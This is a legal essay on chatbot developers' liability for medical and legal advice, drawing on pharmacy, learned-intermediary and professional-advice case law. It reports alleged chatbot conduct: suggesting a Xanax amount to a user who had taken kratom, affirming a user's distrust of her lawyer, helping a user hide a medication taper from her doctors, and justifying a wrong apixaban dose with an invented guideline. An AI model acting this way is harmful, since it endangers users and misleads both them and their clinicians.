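Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student in California who had been talking to ChatGPT for eighteen months. Shortly after midnight on 31 May 2025, he told it that he had taken kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, and asked whether the sedative Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, but still suggested an amount of Xanax and offered to help with other combinations. Within hours, he died of central nervous system depression, with alcohol in his blood as well as the two drugs. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

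A law review essay published that year uses his death to argue that pharmacists' duties should apply to chatbots. It contends that courts have, without using the term, been practising harm reduction, the public health approach of making drug use less dangerous without insisting that people stop first. On this reading, *Happel* requires a chatbot to warn about dangers evident from what the user has already typed, and displaying a warning is even less of a burden than a pharmacist's telephone call. *Hooks* requires it to detect when a user's requests become riskier over time. Nelson's requests did, and ChatGPT, which refused at first, gradually began giving him explicit advice about drugs. *Cottam* requires complete warnings, because a partial one can suggest that the danger is under control.

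The essay argues that a chatbot designed around these duties should refuse a narrow set of acutely dangerous requests, such as how much of a second sedating drug to take, but keep talking to the user. Its answers should draw on authoritative drug references and include practical help, such as the number for Poison Control. It should say that it is an AI and cannot assess the user's condition, and the developer should keep only the data needed for immediate safety. The essay opposes blanket refusals on the grounds that people would turn to worse sources. In Nelson's case, such a chatbot would have declined to suggest an amount, explained that nausea might itself be a sign of danger, and told him where to get help.

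Nelson's question fits *Happel* well, since he supplied the decisive fact in his own message. But ChatGPT did warn him, so his parents don't need a new duty to warn. Their better complaint is that it then gave him dangerous advice. *Cottam* cites a North Carolina decision that a pharmacist who chooses to advise a customer about drug allergies must advise correctly. Under that rule, a pharmacist who told a customer that two drugs were dangerous together and then suggested how much to take would be in serious trouble, even if she had no duty to speak.

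The essay's proposals on data also conflict. It asks developers to keep as little as possible, but a chatbot can detect an eighteen-month pattern only if it has some record of those months. The essay proposes looking for escalating risk within conversations rather than across all of a user's sessions, but this would miss someone who starts a new conversation every night. A duty that depends on stored information could also give developers a reason to store less, which is the argument Wal-Mart made in *Happel*. But developers have a commercial reason to store more, because many users want a chatbot that remembers them. Once a developer offers memory to tailor answers to the user, the Illinois court's point about reliance applies to it almost as well as to a pharmacy that asks about allergies.

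### What a pharmacist has and a chatbot lacks

Pharmacists have licences, see prescriptions and can telephone doctors. Each of these facts supported at least one of the four duties, so some of the duties transfer to chatbots better than others.

The licence matters most in *Riff*. The essay says the duty there came from giving drug information to someone who would rely on it, not from regulation. This understates how much Judge Kelly relied on the profession. He described the degree, internship and examination that Pennsylvania required, and he left it to medical experts to say how carefully a pharmacist should check a doctor's instructions. Chatbot developers have no comparable profession to set a standard.

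A court could still borrow pharmacists' standards for a narrow task that chatbots also perform, such as checking whether two named drugs interact, but borrowing them for a long conversation about pain, sleep and alcohol would be harder. *Cottam* is the easiest of the four cases to apply to a chatbot because it avoids this difficulty. The court said that any person or entity can take on a duty by undertaking a task, and that jurors needed no expert to tell them whether a form would mislead an ordinary reader.

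A pharmacist knows from the prescription which drug a particular person is about to take and at what dose. The person asking a chatbot may be a patient, a nursing student or a novelist, and may list only half of their medicines. *Happel* partly addresses this by requiring a warning only about facts the pharmacy already has. But it also requires knowledge, and in that case a human pharmacist knew that people with Happel's allergies should not take Toradol, whereas nobody at a developer reads the patient's message. The developer could therefore argue that it knows nothing about her, but accepting that argument would excuse the developer because it had automated the work. A better test would be whether the system had the fact available when it answered, as the refill history was on the screen in *Hooks*.

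Two of the duties assume that the pharmacist can telephone a doctor who can correct the problem. A pharmacist who suspects addiction stops the refills and waits for the doctor's instructions. A chatbot usually does not control the supply of the drug and has no doctor to call. It can stop giving encouragement or advice, but that protects the patient less. *Happel*'s duty is easier to apply to a chatbot because the pharmacy could satisfy it by telling the patient directly. Part of *Riff*'s duty is also easier to apply, because a chatbot can ask whether the patient knows the maximum dose and tell her to check with whoever prescribed the drug.

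The pharmacist's role also limits what a chatbot should attempt. The engineer with epilepsy whose parents are suing OpenAI allegedly received a schedule from its chatbot for coming off her medicine. A pharmacist asked for one would normally send her back to the prescribing doctor, and a chatbot with a pharmacist's duties should do the same. A developer that lets its chatbot design the treatment instead has a poor argument for being held only to a pharmacist's standard.

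The case for a duty can also be stronger when no doctor is involved. Courts mostly excuse pharmacists from giving general warnings because a doctor has already considered the patient's needs, but often no doctor has considered the question someone asks a chatbot. In *Whiting v. Rite Aid Corp*, a widow sued over a pharmacist's advice about Sudafed, a decongestant sold without a prescription. Rite Aid argued that pharmacists have no duty to give adequate advice about such drugs, and that the learned intermediary doctrine protected it anyway. The court, applying Utah law, rejected both arguments.

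## The learned intermediary doctrine and the missing doctor

A chatbot developer might try to rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, as Rite Aid did without success. The doctrine protects the maker of a prescription drug or medical device only from claims that it failed to warn the patient of a risk, and only if it adequately warned the prescribing doctor. The doctor, in the words of the Texas Supreme Court in *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2012), "then assumes the duty to pass on the necessary warnings". The doctrine does not protect the maker from a claim that the drug was badly made, and a doctor who fails to pass on the warning may be liable for malpractice.

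### An eye injury and a polio vaccine

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967). Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a common arthritis drug, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Aralen destroys retinal cells in a small proportion of users, who can't be identified in advance. The first medical article on the problem appeared in 1959. Sterling added the risk to a reference card for doctors in 1960 but did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963, too late to prevent Cornish's injury.

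Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn of a risk to a few unusually sensitive people. It cited cases about ordinary shop goods, where a warning is useless to buyers who don't know they are sensitive. The court replied that the buyer of a prescription drug has a doctor, "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer", who could watch for symptoms if the maker described them. The court therefore used the learned intermediary to explain why a warning could have worked, and Cornish kept her damages. The court also refused to let Sterling blame her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. If Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable whatever they did.

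The Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) gave the doctrine its classic justification. Sellers must normally warn the people who will use their goods. Judge Wisdom explained that prescription drugs are an exception because they are complex and affect people differently, and because the doctor makes "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". But the court ruled against Wyeth. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas had given its live polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who caught polio and was paralysed from the waist down. The nurse had read Wyeth's printed warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Wyeth had reason to know that such clinics vaccinated everyone who came, with no doctor considering each child, so it had to warn the parents or make sure someone else did.

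Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, quoted in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), later combined both halves of *Reyes* into one rule. The maker must give reasonable warnings to the prescriber and any other health professionals who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient if it knows, or should know, that they will not be.

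### Three premises and two exceptions

The doctrine assumes that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks and benefits for that patient, and is the one who discusses them with the patient. *Reyes* states the first two premises. For the third, Bexis (2026), on a blog for drug makers' lawyers, quotes an Arkansas decision saying that a duty to warn patients directly would interfere with their relationship with the doctor.

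The first two premises did not hold in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a Ninth Circuit case on which *Reyes* relied. West Yellowstone, Montana, had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran its mass polio vaccination in March 1963. Glynn Davis, who was 39, took the vaccine and was paralysed. Wyeth's salesman had helped organise the campaign, with posters urging people to "KO Polio", and knew of official warnings about the risk to adults. He passed these warnings on to the medical society in charge, but nobody told the pharmacist or the public.

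Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. The court compared that risk with the risk of going without the vaccine. The official prediction for 1962 was about 0.9 natural cases per million people over 20, so for Davis the two risks were about equal. He was entitled to choose between them, or to have a doctor choose for him. A chatbot developer that dismisses an error as rare would likewise have to say how much the user could gain by following the advice.

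*Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive implant that doctors insert under the skin of the arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scars. A doctor still had to examine each woman and insert the implant, but the doctrine's premise that only the doctor talks to the patient about the drug no longer held, because Wyeth was talking to her too. The court held that a manufacturer that makes direct claims to consumers should not be "unqualifiedly relieved" of its duty to warn them.

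The Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *Centocor*. Patricia Hamilton developed a lupus-like illness while taking Remicade. According to the court, the maker had warned her doctors about this risk, and she had seen an informational video at a clinic. The court rejected the lower court's exception to the doctrine for advertising to consumers and joined the majority of states (Hendrix, 2012, *Texas Supreme Court Upholds Learned Intermediary Rule*).

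The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their rules. Hamilton's doctors all knew of the risk, and she had no evidence that a fuller warning would have changed anyone's decision, according to Gordon Rees' *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Advertising Exception to Learned Intermediary Doctrine*. She could have lost on causation even in New Jersey. *Perez* seems the better general rule, because a company that chooses to describe its product to patients can mislead them by leaving out the dangers, as CVS did with its incomplete list of side effects. A doctor's knowledge does not correct that unless the doctor shares it with the patient.

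California has since made causation easier to prove. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) explains that in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the state's highest court reaffirmed the doctrine but held that a patient need not show that a stronger warning would have stopped the doctor from prescribing. It is enough to show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

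### AI that advises a doctor

Etkin and Joralemon apply the doctrine to two arrangements. In the first, the AI is part of a hospital's records system and flags drug interactions or suggests doses to a doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. They think the doctrine may still protect the AI's developer in this arrangement from a claim of failing to warn the patient.

American regulation also relies on that doctor. Federal law treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but some software that supports health professionals falls outside FDA oversight. To qualify under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the software must, among other things, let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. Lanphear (2026) points out in *AI Enters the Exam Room* that software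 that advises patients directly does not fit this exemption.

Xu argues that language models cannot meet the requirement. The reasons a model gives are more output, not a record of how it reached its answer. Its citations may be invented, or may be real but fail to support the claim. It usually presents one confident recommendation, which hides the uncertainty. The first objection seems too demanding, because a human colleague's stated reasons may not be what persuaded her either, and a doctor can still check whether they are sound. False citations are more serious, because the doctor would rely on them to check the reasons.

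Xu's example is an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms, has a creatinine level of 1.7 (a sign of weak kidneys), and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The label halves the usual dose of 5 milligrams twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 or higher. This patient meets all three. The AI recommends the full dose and invents a guideline to justify it. The doctor, short of time, approves it, and the patient bleeds severely.

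The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider doubts that doctors can act as intermediaries for such systems. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025), she argues that courts will deny injured patients fair compensation if they rely on doctors' expertise and the FDA's review. Etkin and Joralemon cite this article for the objection that doctors cannot meaningfully mediate a system whose reasoning is hidden from them. In an earlier article, *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Tschider calls the underlying problem "dynamic inscrutability", meaning that some medical AI is opaque and changes as it learns from new data.

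Innovations Magazine (2022) replies that a doctor is still in a better position than an untrained patient to weigh the risks of an AI device. That is true, but the developer is often in a better position than either, because it can test the system on thousands of cases, while a doctor sees one plausible answer at a time.

Tschider's objection is persuasive for some systems and much less so for others. Doctors have always prescribed drugs without being able to observe what they do inside a particular patient. They manage because they know from trials how often a drug causes harm, in whom, and what the early signs are. A doctor can handle an opaque AI similarly if she knows where it tends to fail and can check the answer by other means. In Xu's example, the doctor could have compared three numbers with the label in a minute. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar failure in *Mata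 v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers, which was fair because anyone can look up a court decision. But if a system predicts a disease from patterns in a scan that no radiologist can see, the doctor has nothing comparable to look up.

The doctrine can partly account for this difference, because it protects a maker only if the warning was adequate. Cornish's doctors could have tested her eyes if Sterling had warned them about retinal damage, but a notice that the AI "may make mistakes" gives a doctor nothing to watch for. A developer seeking this protection should have to warn doctors of specific failures, for example that its system often misses interactions with heart drugs. If it cannot, doctors are arguably not "in a position to reduce the risks of harm", and the developer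 has no reason under section 6(d) to rely on them.

A doctor may also be present without making any judgment. Xu imagines a clinic whose chatbot rates patients' suicide risk. Clinicians review only the ratings above a threshold, and over a year they have accepted 99% of the "low-risk" ones. This resembles the clinic in *Reyes*, where a trained nurse gave the vaccine but nobody weighed the risk to Anita. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that oversight requires competence and independence, not just a human in the process.

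Even where the doctrine applies, it covers only warnings. The patient on apixaban could still argue that the system was defectively designed because it did not check its doses against the label.

### AI that advises the patient

In the other arrangement, the patient asks the chatbot and no clinician sees the answer. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that this removes the basis for protecting the developer, since courts have consistently held that a maker must warn patients directly when there is no intermediary. Texas courts would probably agree despite *Centocor*, because the state's Supreme Court said that the doctrine generally applies "within the context of a physician-patient relationship" (quoted in Gordon Rees' *Texas Adopts Learned Intermediary Doctrine*).

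Losing this defence does not by itself make a developer liable. The doctrine is an exception to the duty to warn that sellers of goods owe to users, so a drug maker that cannot rely on it owes that duty as usual. A publisher has no such duty. The Paxlovid patient must therefore establish that the developer owed her a duty, perhaps because the chatbot is a product or because the developer undertook to check her medicines, before the absence of a doctor can help her case.

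The doctor who prescribed the Paxlovid was an intermediary between the drug's maker and the patient. The developer might cite her involvement in its own defense, but she saw neither the patient's question nor the chatbot's answer, so she had no chance to correct it. The answer may even have made her job harder, if the patient felt reassured and did not mention verapamil to her.

The developer can also easily reach the patient. In *Davis*, the Ninth Circuit said that the maker of an ordinary prescription drug can hardly get a warning to the patient except through the doctor. A chatbot is already talking to the patient and can include the warning in its reply.

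### Does "consult your doctor" supply the missing doctor?

Chatbots often tell people to consult a doctor, and a developer could argue that this restores the intermediary. The advice is frequently good, and a user who follows it gets a doctor who can examine her and read her records, as the doctrine assumes.

But the doctrine requires the maker to warn the doctor, and a developer that writes "consult your doctor" has not done so. In *Davis*, the court said that Wyeth could either warn the public itself or oblige the medical society to do it, and telling a patient to consult her doctor does neither. She may not have a doctor, and Etkin and Joralemon note that people without access to one are among the people chatbots can help most.

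Lanphear, who writes as a defence lawyer, also doubts that disclaimers will be enough. She discusses an AI health feature that reads users' medical records and answers questions about their symptoms, medicines and test results. Its developer says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but she expects plaintiffs to argue that the design encourages the use that the disclaimer rules out. The disclaimer may also fail if a user asks the chatbot whether it is giving medical advice and the answer contradicts the disclaimer. She mentions a study in *Nature Medicine* in which an AI health tool recommended routine care for some simulated cases that the researchers classed as emergencies. A general reminder to see a doctor would not correct that error, because the tool would already have told the patient that she could wait.

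A more specific referral gives the developer a much stronger defense. Suppose the chatbot writes that Paxlovid can make verapamil build up to a dangerous level, and that the patient should call her pharmacist or prescriber today, before taking both. If she ignores this and is hurt, she has a weak case. But the developer's defense is then that it warned her directly, so it does not need the learned intermediary doctrine.

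### Could the chatbot be the intermediary?

*A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, considers whether an AI that replaces the doctor should itself count as the learned intermediary. A drug maker would then satisfy its duty by informing the chatbot, perhaps with warnings formatted for software to read. The firm reasons that the doctrine relies on doctors knowing more about medicines than consumers do, and that this could also be true of an AI acting alone.

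The suggestion that a chatbot could serve as a learned intermediary has some basis. A chatbot with access to a patient's records may have more information about her than a hurried doctor does, and it communicates with her directly. Some courts have also accepted intermediaries who are not physicians. The case-law site Go Syfert quotes a Montana decision listing courts that accepted nurses who gave vaccines and nurses who prescribed drugs without a physician's supervision.

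But all of those nurses were licensed professionals whom a patient could hold responsible. Butler Snow's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, which defends the doctrine, stresses that state law already imposes duties on the people who prescribe. The doctrine moves the duty to warn from the drug maker to the doctor. If a court moved it to a chatbot whose developer owed the patient nothing, a patient who never received the warning could not sue anyone for withholding it. So a court should accept the argument only if the developer takes on the doctor's duty to pass warnings on, which would benefit drug makers at developers' expense.

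It would also be hard to show that a chatbot had received the warning. Sterling's revised card did not clearly satisfy the company's duty to warn, because the jury could find that doctors rarely looked at such cards. A drug maker that posts a new warning in a database is in a similar position if the model learned from older data and does not check the database. Only the developer can make sure that the model checks it.

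The argument would also change little at present, because prescription drugs still normally require a human prescriber whom the maker can warn, and makers of non-prescription drugs must already warn buyers on the label. The nearest exception Etkin and Joralemon mention is a pilot programme in Utah, where an AI platform called Doctronic is allowed to renew prescriptions for certain medicines. If a drug's maker announced a new danger between renewals, a court might have to decide whether warning Doctronic was enough.

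### Should doctors ask about chatbots?

Etkin and Joralemon think that doctors may soon have a duty to ask patients what a chatbot has told them. The duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, under which doctors are held to the standard of a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty. The more common chatbot advice becomes, the harder it is for a doctor to say that she could not have expected it.

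Hospital accreditation standards already require clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including supplements. But that question can miss a drug the patient is only thinking of taking, one she has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice, or a diagnosis she has reached with its help. Etkin and Joralemon propose adding one intake question about whether the patient has used a chatbot for advice on medicines or symptoms. Doctors should then assess the advice independently and record why they accepted or rejected it.

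Asking patients whether they have used AI takes little effort, and they may not raise the subject themselves. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed most of their patients used it. Research on herbal and similar remedies found that patients disclosed them only about a third of the time, often because nobody asked.

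Asking can help only patients who see a doctor before they act, and who answer honestly. ChatGPT allegedly helped the engineer with epilepsy hide from her doctors that she was coming off her medicine. A doctor's failure to ask should not excuse the developer either. Sterling could not escape liability by pointing out that Cornish's doctors should have read the journals, and a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice has an even weaker excuse if the doctor never knew about the conversation. A jury might still divide the blame between the developer and the doctor, as one did between Patricia Riff's pharmacy and her doctor.

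## When general information becomes personal advice

A doctor who tells a patient that she can take Paxlovid with verapamil must meet the standard of a competent doctor. On the professional-adviser view, a chatbot's developer should meet the same standard if the chatbot gives her that advice based on her own dose and kidney results. The reasoning is that she acts on the advice in the same way, and automating the consultation should not reduce the developer's duty to her.

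The University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech* summarizes a 2023 essay in which Jane Bambauer, a law professor, argues that courts should instead start by presuming that AI output carries the same duties as Google search results or mass media. It adds that courts could come to see specialized systems for medicine or finance as virtual physicians or advisers. Even supporters of the professional-adviser view need not treat every answer as a consultation, so both sides need a way to tell information from advice. Courts have drawn that line for share tips, probate forms and bankruptcy software.

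### Share tips and a book about probate

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after he was convicted of misappropriating funds and other offences, then tried to stop him publishing his investment newsletter. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because Congress had mainly wanted the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to regulate personalized advice. The Act excludes genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* notes. Lowe could rely on that exclusion as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal".

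Lowe's newsletter told readers which shares to buy and sell, so a recommendation can be quite specific without being personal. A chatbot that names the same three funds to everyone who asks about retirement resembles that newsletter. If it names them after a user has listed her age, debts and savings, it is closer to the advisers Congress meant to regulate.

New York's courts drew a similar line for legal advice. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote *How To Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions for passing on property without the court process that settles a dead person's estate. The New York County Lawyers' Association asked the courts to punish Dacey and his publishers for contempt and to forbid the unlawful practice of law, according to the 1967 opinion on Go Syfert. An intermediate court ruled against Dacey over Justice Stevens's dissent, which the state's highest court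 adopted when it reversed the decision.

Stevens thought that practising law meant advising "a particular person in a particular situation". Dacey sold his book to the public and had no relationship of trust with any reader. Stevens also wrote, in a passage quoted in vLex's *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey*, that everyone has a right to represent himself and "to assume the risks" of doing so. Dacey's readers had to work out for themselves which form suited them and how to fill it in.

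### Software that chose for its user

Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for access to a website that prepared bankruptcy petitions. He typed in his details, and the site's program determined where to put them on the official forms, selected the exemptions (property a bankrupt person may keep) he should claim, and supplied the legal citations. The site advertised the program as an expert system that knew the law.

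The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Reynoso* (2007) that the company behind the site had practised law without a licence, even though no human had considered Reynoso's case. The court described the service as "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". But it limited its decision to this program and how the company had presented it, and left open whether offering other software might also count as practising law.

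*Lowe*, *Dacey* and *Reynoso* concerned who needs a licence to give advice. None decided who must compensate a customer for bad advice, which is a separate question because an adviser can give good or careless advice with or without a licence. The cases help to identify personal advice, but a patient suing for negligence would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care.

### Heller's credit reference

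The English case *Hedley Byrne* concerned a duty of care over a bank's credit reference. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to book advertising for its client Easipower and would have to pay for it if Easipower did not. Through its own bank, the agency asked Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

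Lord Reid reasoned that someone who knows another person is relying on his skill and judgment has three choices. He can say nothing, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case he accepts a duty to take care. Heller had written that its reply was "without responsibility", so the agency lost. The case nevertheless established that a careless speaker can owe compensation for purely financial loss if he assumed responsibility for what he said and the other person reasonably relied on it. Lord Reid did not think the duty would usually cover opinions offered on social occasions.

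Developers' disclaimers resemble Heller's, but in English law the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now prevents a business from using such a notice to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by negligence. A disclaimer might therefore protect a developer from a claim by a user who lost money on shares, but not from one by a patient who fainted and broke a hip.

### Where a chatbot's answer crosses the line

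In these cases, a statement looked more like professional advice if it addressed one person, used facts about their situation, recommended one of their options and invited them to rely on it.

Unlike a newsletter, every chatbot reply is addressed to one person. That alone can't create a professional's duty, because then answering a question about the capital of Peru would count as a consultation.

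A better sign of personal advice is that the answer uses the person's facts. A tenant who asks whether Illinois allows subletting wants a general rule. If she pastes in her lease and her landlord's emails, the answer should depend on her circumstances, as Reynoso's petition depended on his. But a chatbot may fail to use the facts it has, as when a patient mentions verapamil and gets a generic answer about Paxlovid. The answer was not tailored to her, but she had good reason to think it was. A court should therefore consider the facts a user could reasonably expect the chatbot to use, whether or not it used them.

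Choosing among options comes closest to what people pay professionals for. A chatbot makes that choice for a tenant with a broken boiler if it tells her to stop paying rent instead of explaining what she can do. This feature is also too broad by itself. Tax software chooses deductions based on its user's answers, but where it applies a fixed rule, it works more like a calculator than an accountant. The comparison with a professional is most convincing when the choice takes judgment, such as weighing the risk of lowering a patient's verapamil dose against the risk of going without Paxlovid.

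Developers send mixed signals about whether users should rely on their chatbots. OpenAI has told a court that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice, but in the same filing it called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Wong thinks an English court would look at the purpose of everything the provider had represented. In Wong's view, the court would not consider only the contract and fixed warnings, because a general disclaimer could then cancel a duty that plainly arises when a human gives detailed advice for a fee. Nor would it count everything the chatbot said, because a user could then create a duty by tricking the chatbot into calling itself a doctor.

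An answer seems best classed as personal advice if it recommended a course of action to a user based on her own facts, and the developer had given her reason to rely on it. By that test, "Do Paxlovid and verapamil interact?" is a reference question, while "I take 240 milligrams of verapamil and my kidneys are weak, so should I halve it while I'm on Paxlovid?" is a request for medical advice. The same user could ask both within a minute, so a court would have to classify each answer rather than the chatbot, and a developer could not settle the matter in advance by calling its product a research aid.

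### An airline's promise

The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) won without showing that anyone had given him professional advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) notes that Air Canada argued the chatbot had operated autonomously. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, both static pages and the chatbot, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

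The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is easier to defend than a similar ruling against OpenAI would be. Air Canada's chatbot was describing fares that the airline set and could easily check, whereas a developer doesn't set the rules of pharmacology or Illinois contract law. But the tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, and that reasoning helps any user who is told to verify an answer she had no reason to doubt.

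### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The most prominent American test of the professional-adviser view comes from the insurer Nippon Life, which never asked ChatGPT for advice. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the company over disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled, gave up all claims about her policy, and agreed to end the case permanently. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not.

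According to the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in Chicago's federal court in March, she then uploaded the lawyer's message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly told her he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied because second thoughts were not a valid reason. She then filed dozens of other documents, including 44 motions and similar requests in a second lawsuit. One filing cited a court decision that does not exist. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts the insurer's cost of responding at $300,000.

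Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helping her abuse the court process. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, the company argued that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill to apply because it is not a person, and that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself with ChatGPT's help. The case was still pending in October.

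In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) thinks a human friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the licensing law. He adds that Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute. A 1917 Illinois law bars corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals.

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person seems weak, because the defendant is OpenAI. The program that chose Reynoso's exemptions was not a person either, but the Ninth Circuit still held the company behind it responsible. Nippon makes a similar reply, according to Kalish. OpenAI's argument about self-representation is stronger, and it resembles Justice Stevens's defence of people who used Dacey's book. But Dacey's book could not read a lawyer's letter and pass judgment on him. OpenAI can better distinguish *Reynoso*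 by pointing out that it sells a general-purpose program and did not advertise it as a bankruptcy expert.

Nippon also alleges that in October 2025 OpenAI added a term forbidding people to use ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. If so, OpenAI itself distinguishes tailored advice from general information. But restricting users does little to protect them if ChatGPT still gives the advice.

A victory for Nippon would do little to establish what OpenAI owed Dela Torre. Licensing laws mainly protect clients from incompetent advisers, but the plaintiff here is the client's opponent. A competent lawyer who read the settlement would have told Dela Torre the same thing her own lawyer did. If she could show that ChatGPT's contrary advice had cost her money, a claim of her own would test the professional-adviser view more directly. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* instead compares Nippon's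 case with the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, which concerned how the company had designed its service. That comparison would bring the dispute closer to the product view.

### The medical suits

Several users and families have accused ChatGPT of practising medicine, though their claims remain allegations. In a 2026 California case, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The parents of Bowen Wan, the engineer with epilepsy, make a similar accusation over her tapering schedule.

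Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI for negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine". The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that ChatGPT allegedly urged him to stay "recliner-bound" until he had eight to ten more episodes, and that doctors said his immobility had probably worsened the clots in his lungs. He wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), his lawyer says a physician who did what ChatGPT did would be guilty of malpractice, while OpenAI's spokesman says ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

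If the allegations are true, Winters's and Sam Nelson's conversations both easily meet the test of recommending a course of action based on the user's own facts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that Nelson's parents say ChatGPT suggested he could add Benadryl to get the effect he wanted. OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor is not enough to defeat the negligence claims, because someone can owe a duty of care for medical advice without being a doctor.

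### Whose standard, without a licence or a human?

A court could compare a chatbot's advice on verapamil with what a competent doctor would have said, and could hear from doctors as expert witnesses. A developer can object that a professional standard makes no sense for a program with no training, licence or judgment to examine, but New York's highest court applied such a standard to an unlicensed practitioner in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A chiropractor without a medical licence had treated a woman who then became paralysed. The court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, but that she could win by showing that he had lacked the skill and care of a qualified practitioner. It held him to that standard because he had offered to treat patients.

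The absence of human judgment is a harder problem. Any carelessness by the chiropractor happened while he was treating his patient, but nobody at the developer was dealing with the Paxlovid patient when she got her answer.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with unintended harm. The statement is not binding, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce kept its earlier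 draft's main position that existing contract and tort law can handle most cases.

According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce concluded that when a chatbot makes a false statement, a court should look for carelessness in the decisions that allowed it, such as those about design, testing and deployment. A business may be responsible if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it or implies that the chatbot's statements are true. But someone who merely passes on information labelled as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Developers will no doubt argue that this describes them, but their position is weaker than that of a person who forwards a chatbot's answer, because they built the system and advertise what it can do.

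The taskforce also thinks that vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for its employees' careless work even if it chose and trained them well. Suppose a clinic's nurse carelessly tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, and the patient is injured. The patient can recover damages from the clinic without proving anything about how it trained the nurse. If the clinic replaces the nurse with a chatbot that gives the same answer, the patient is worse off, because she has to investigate how the chatbot was designed and tested.

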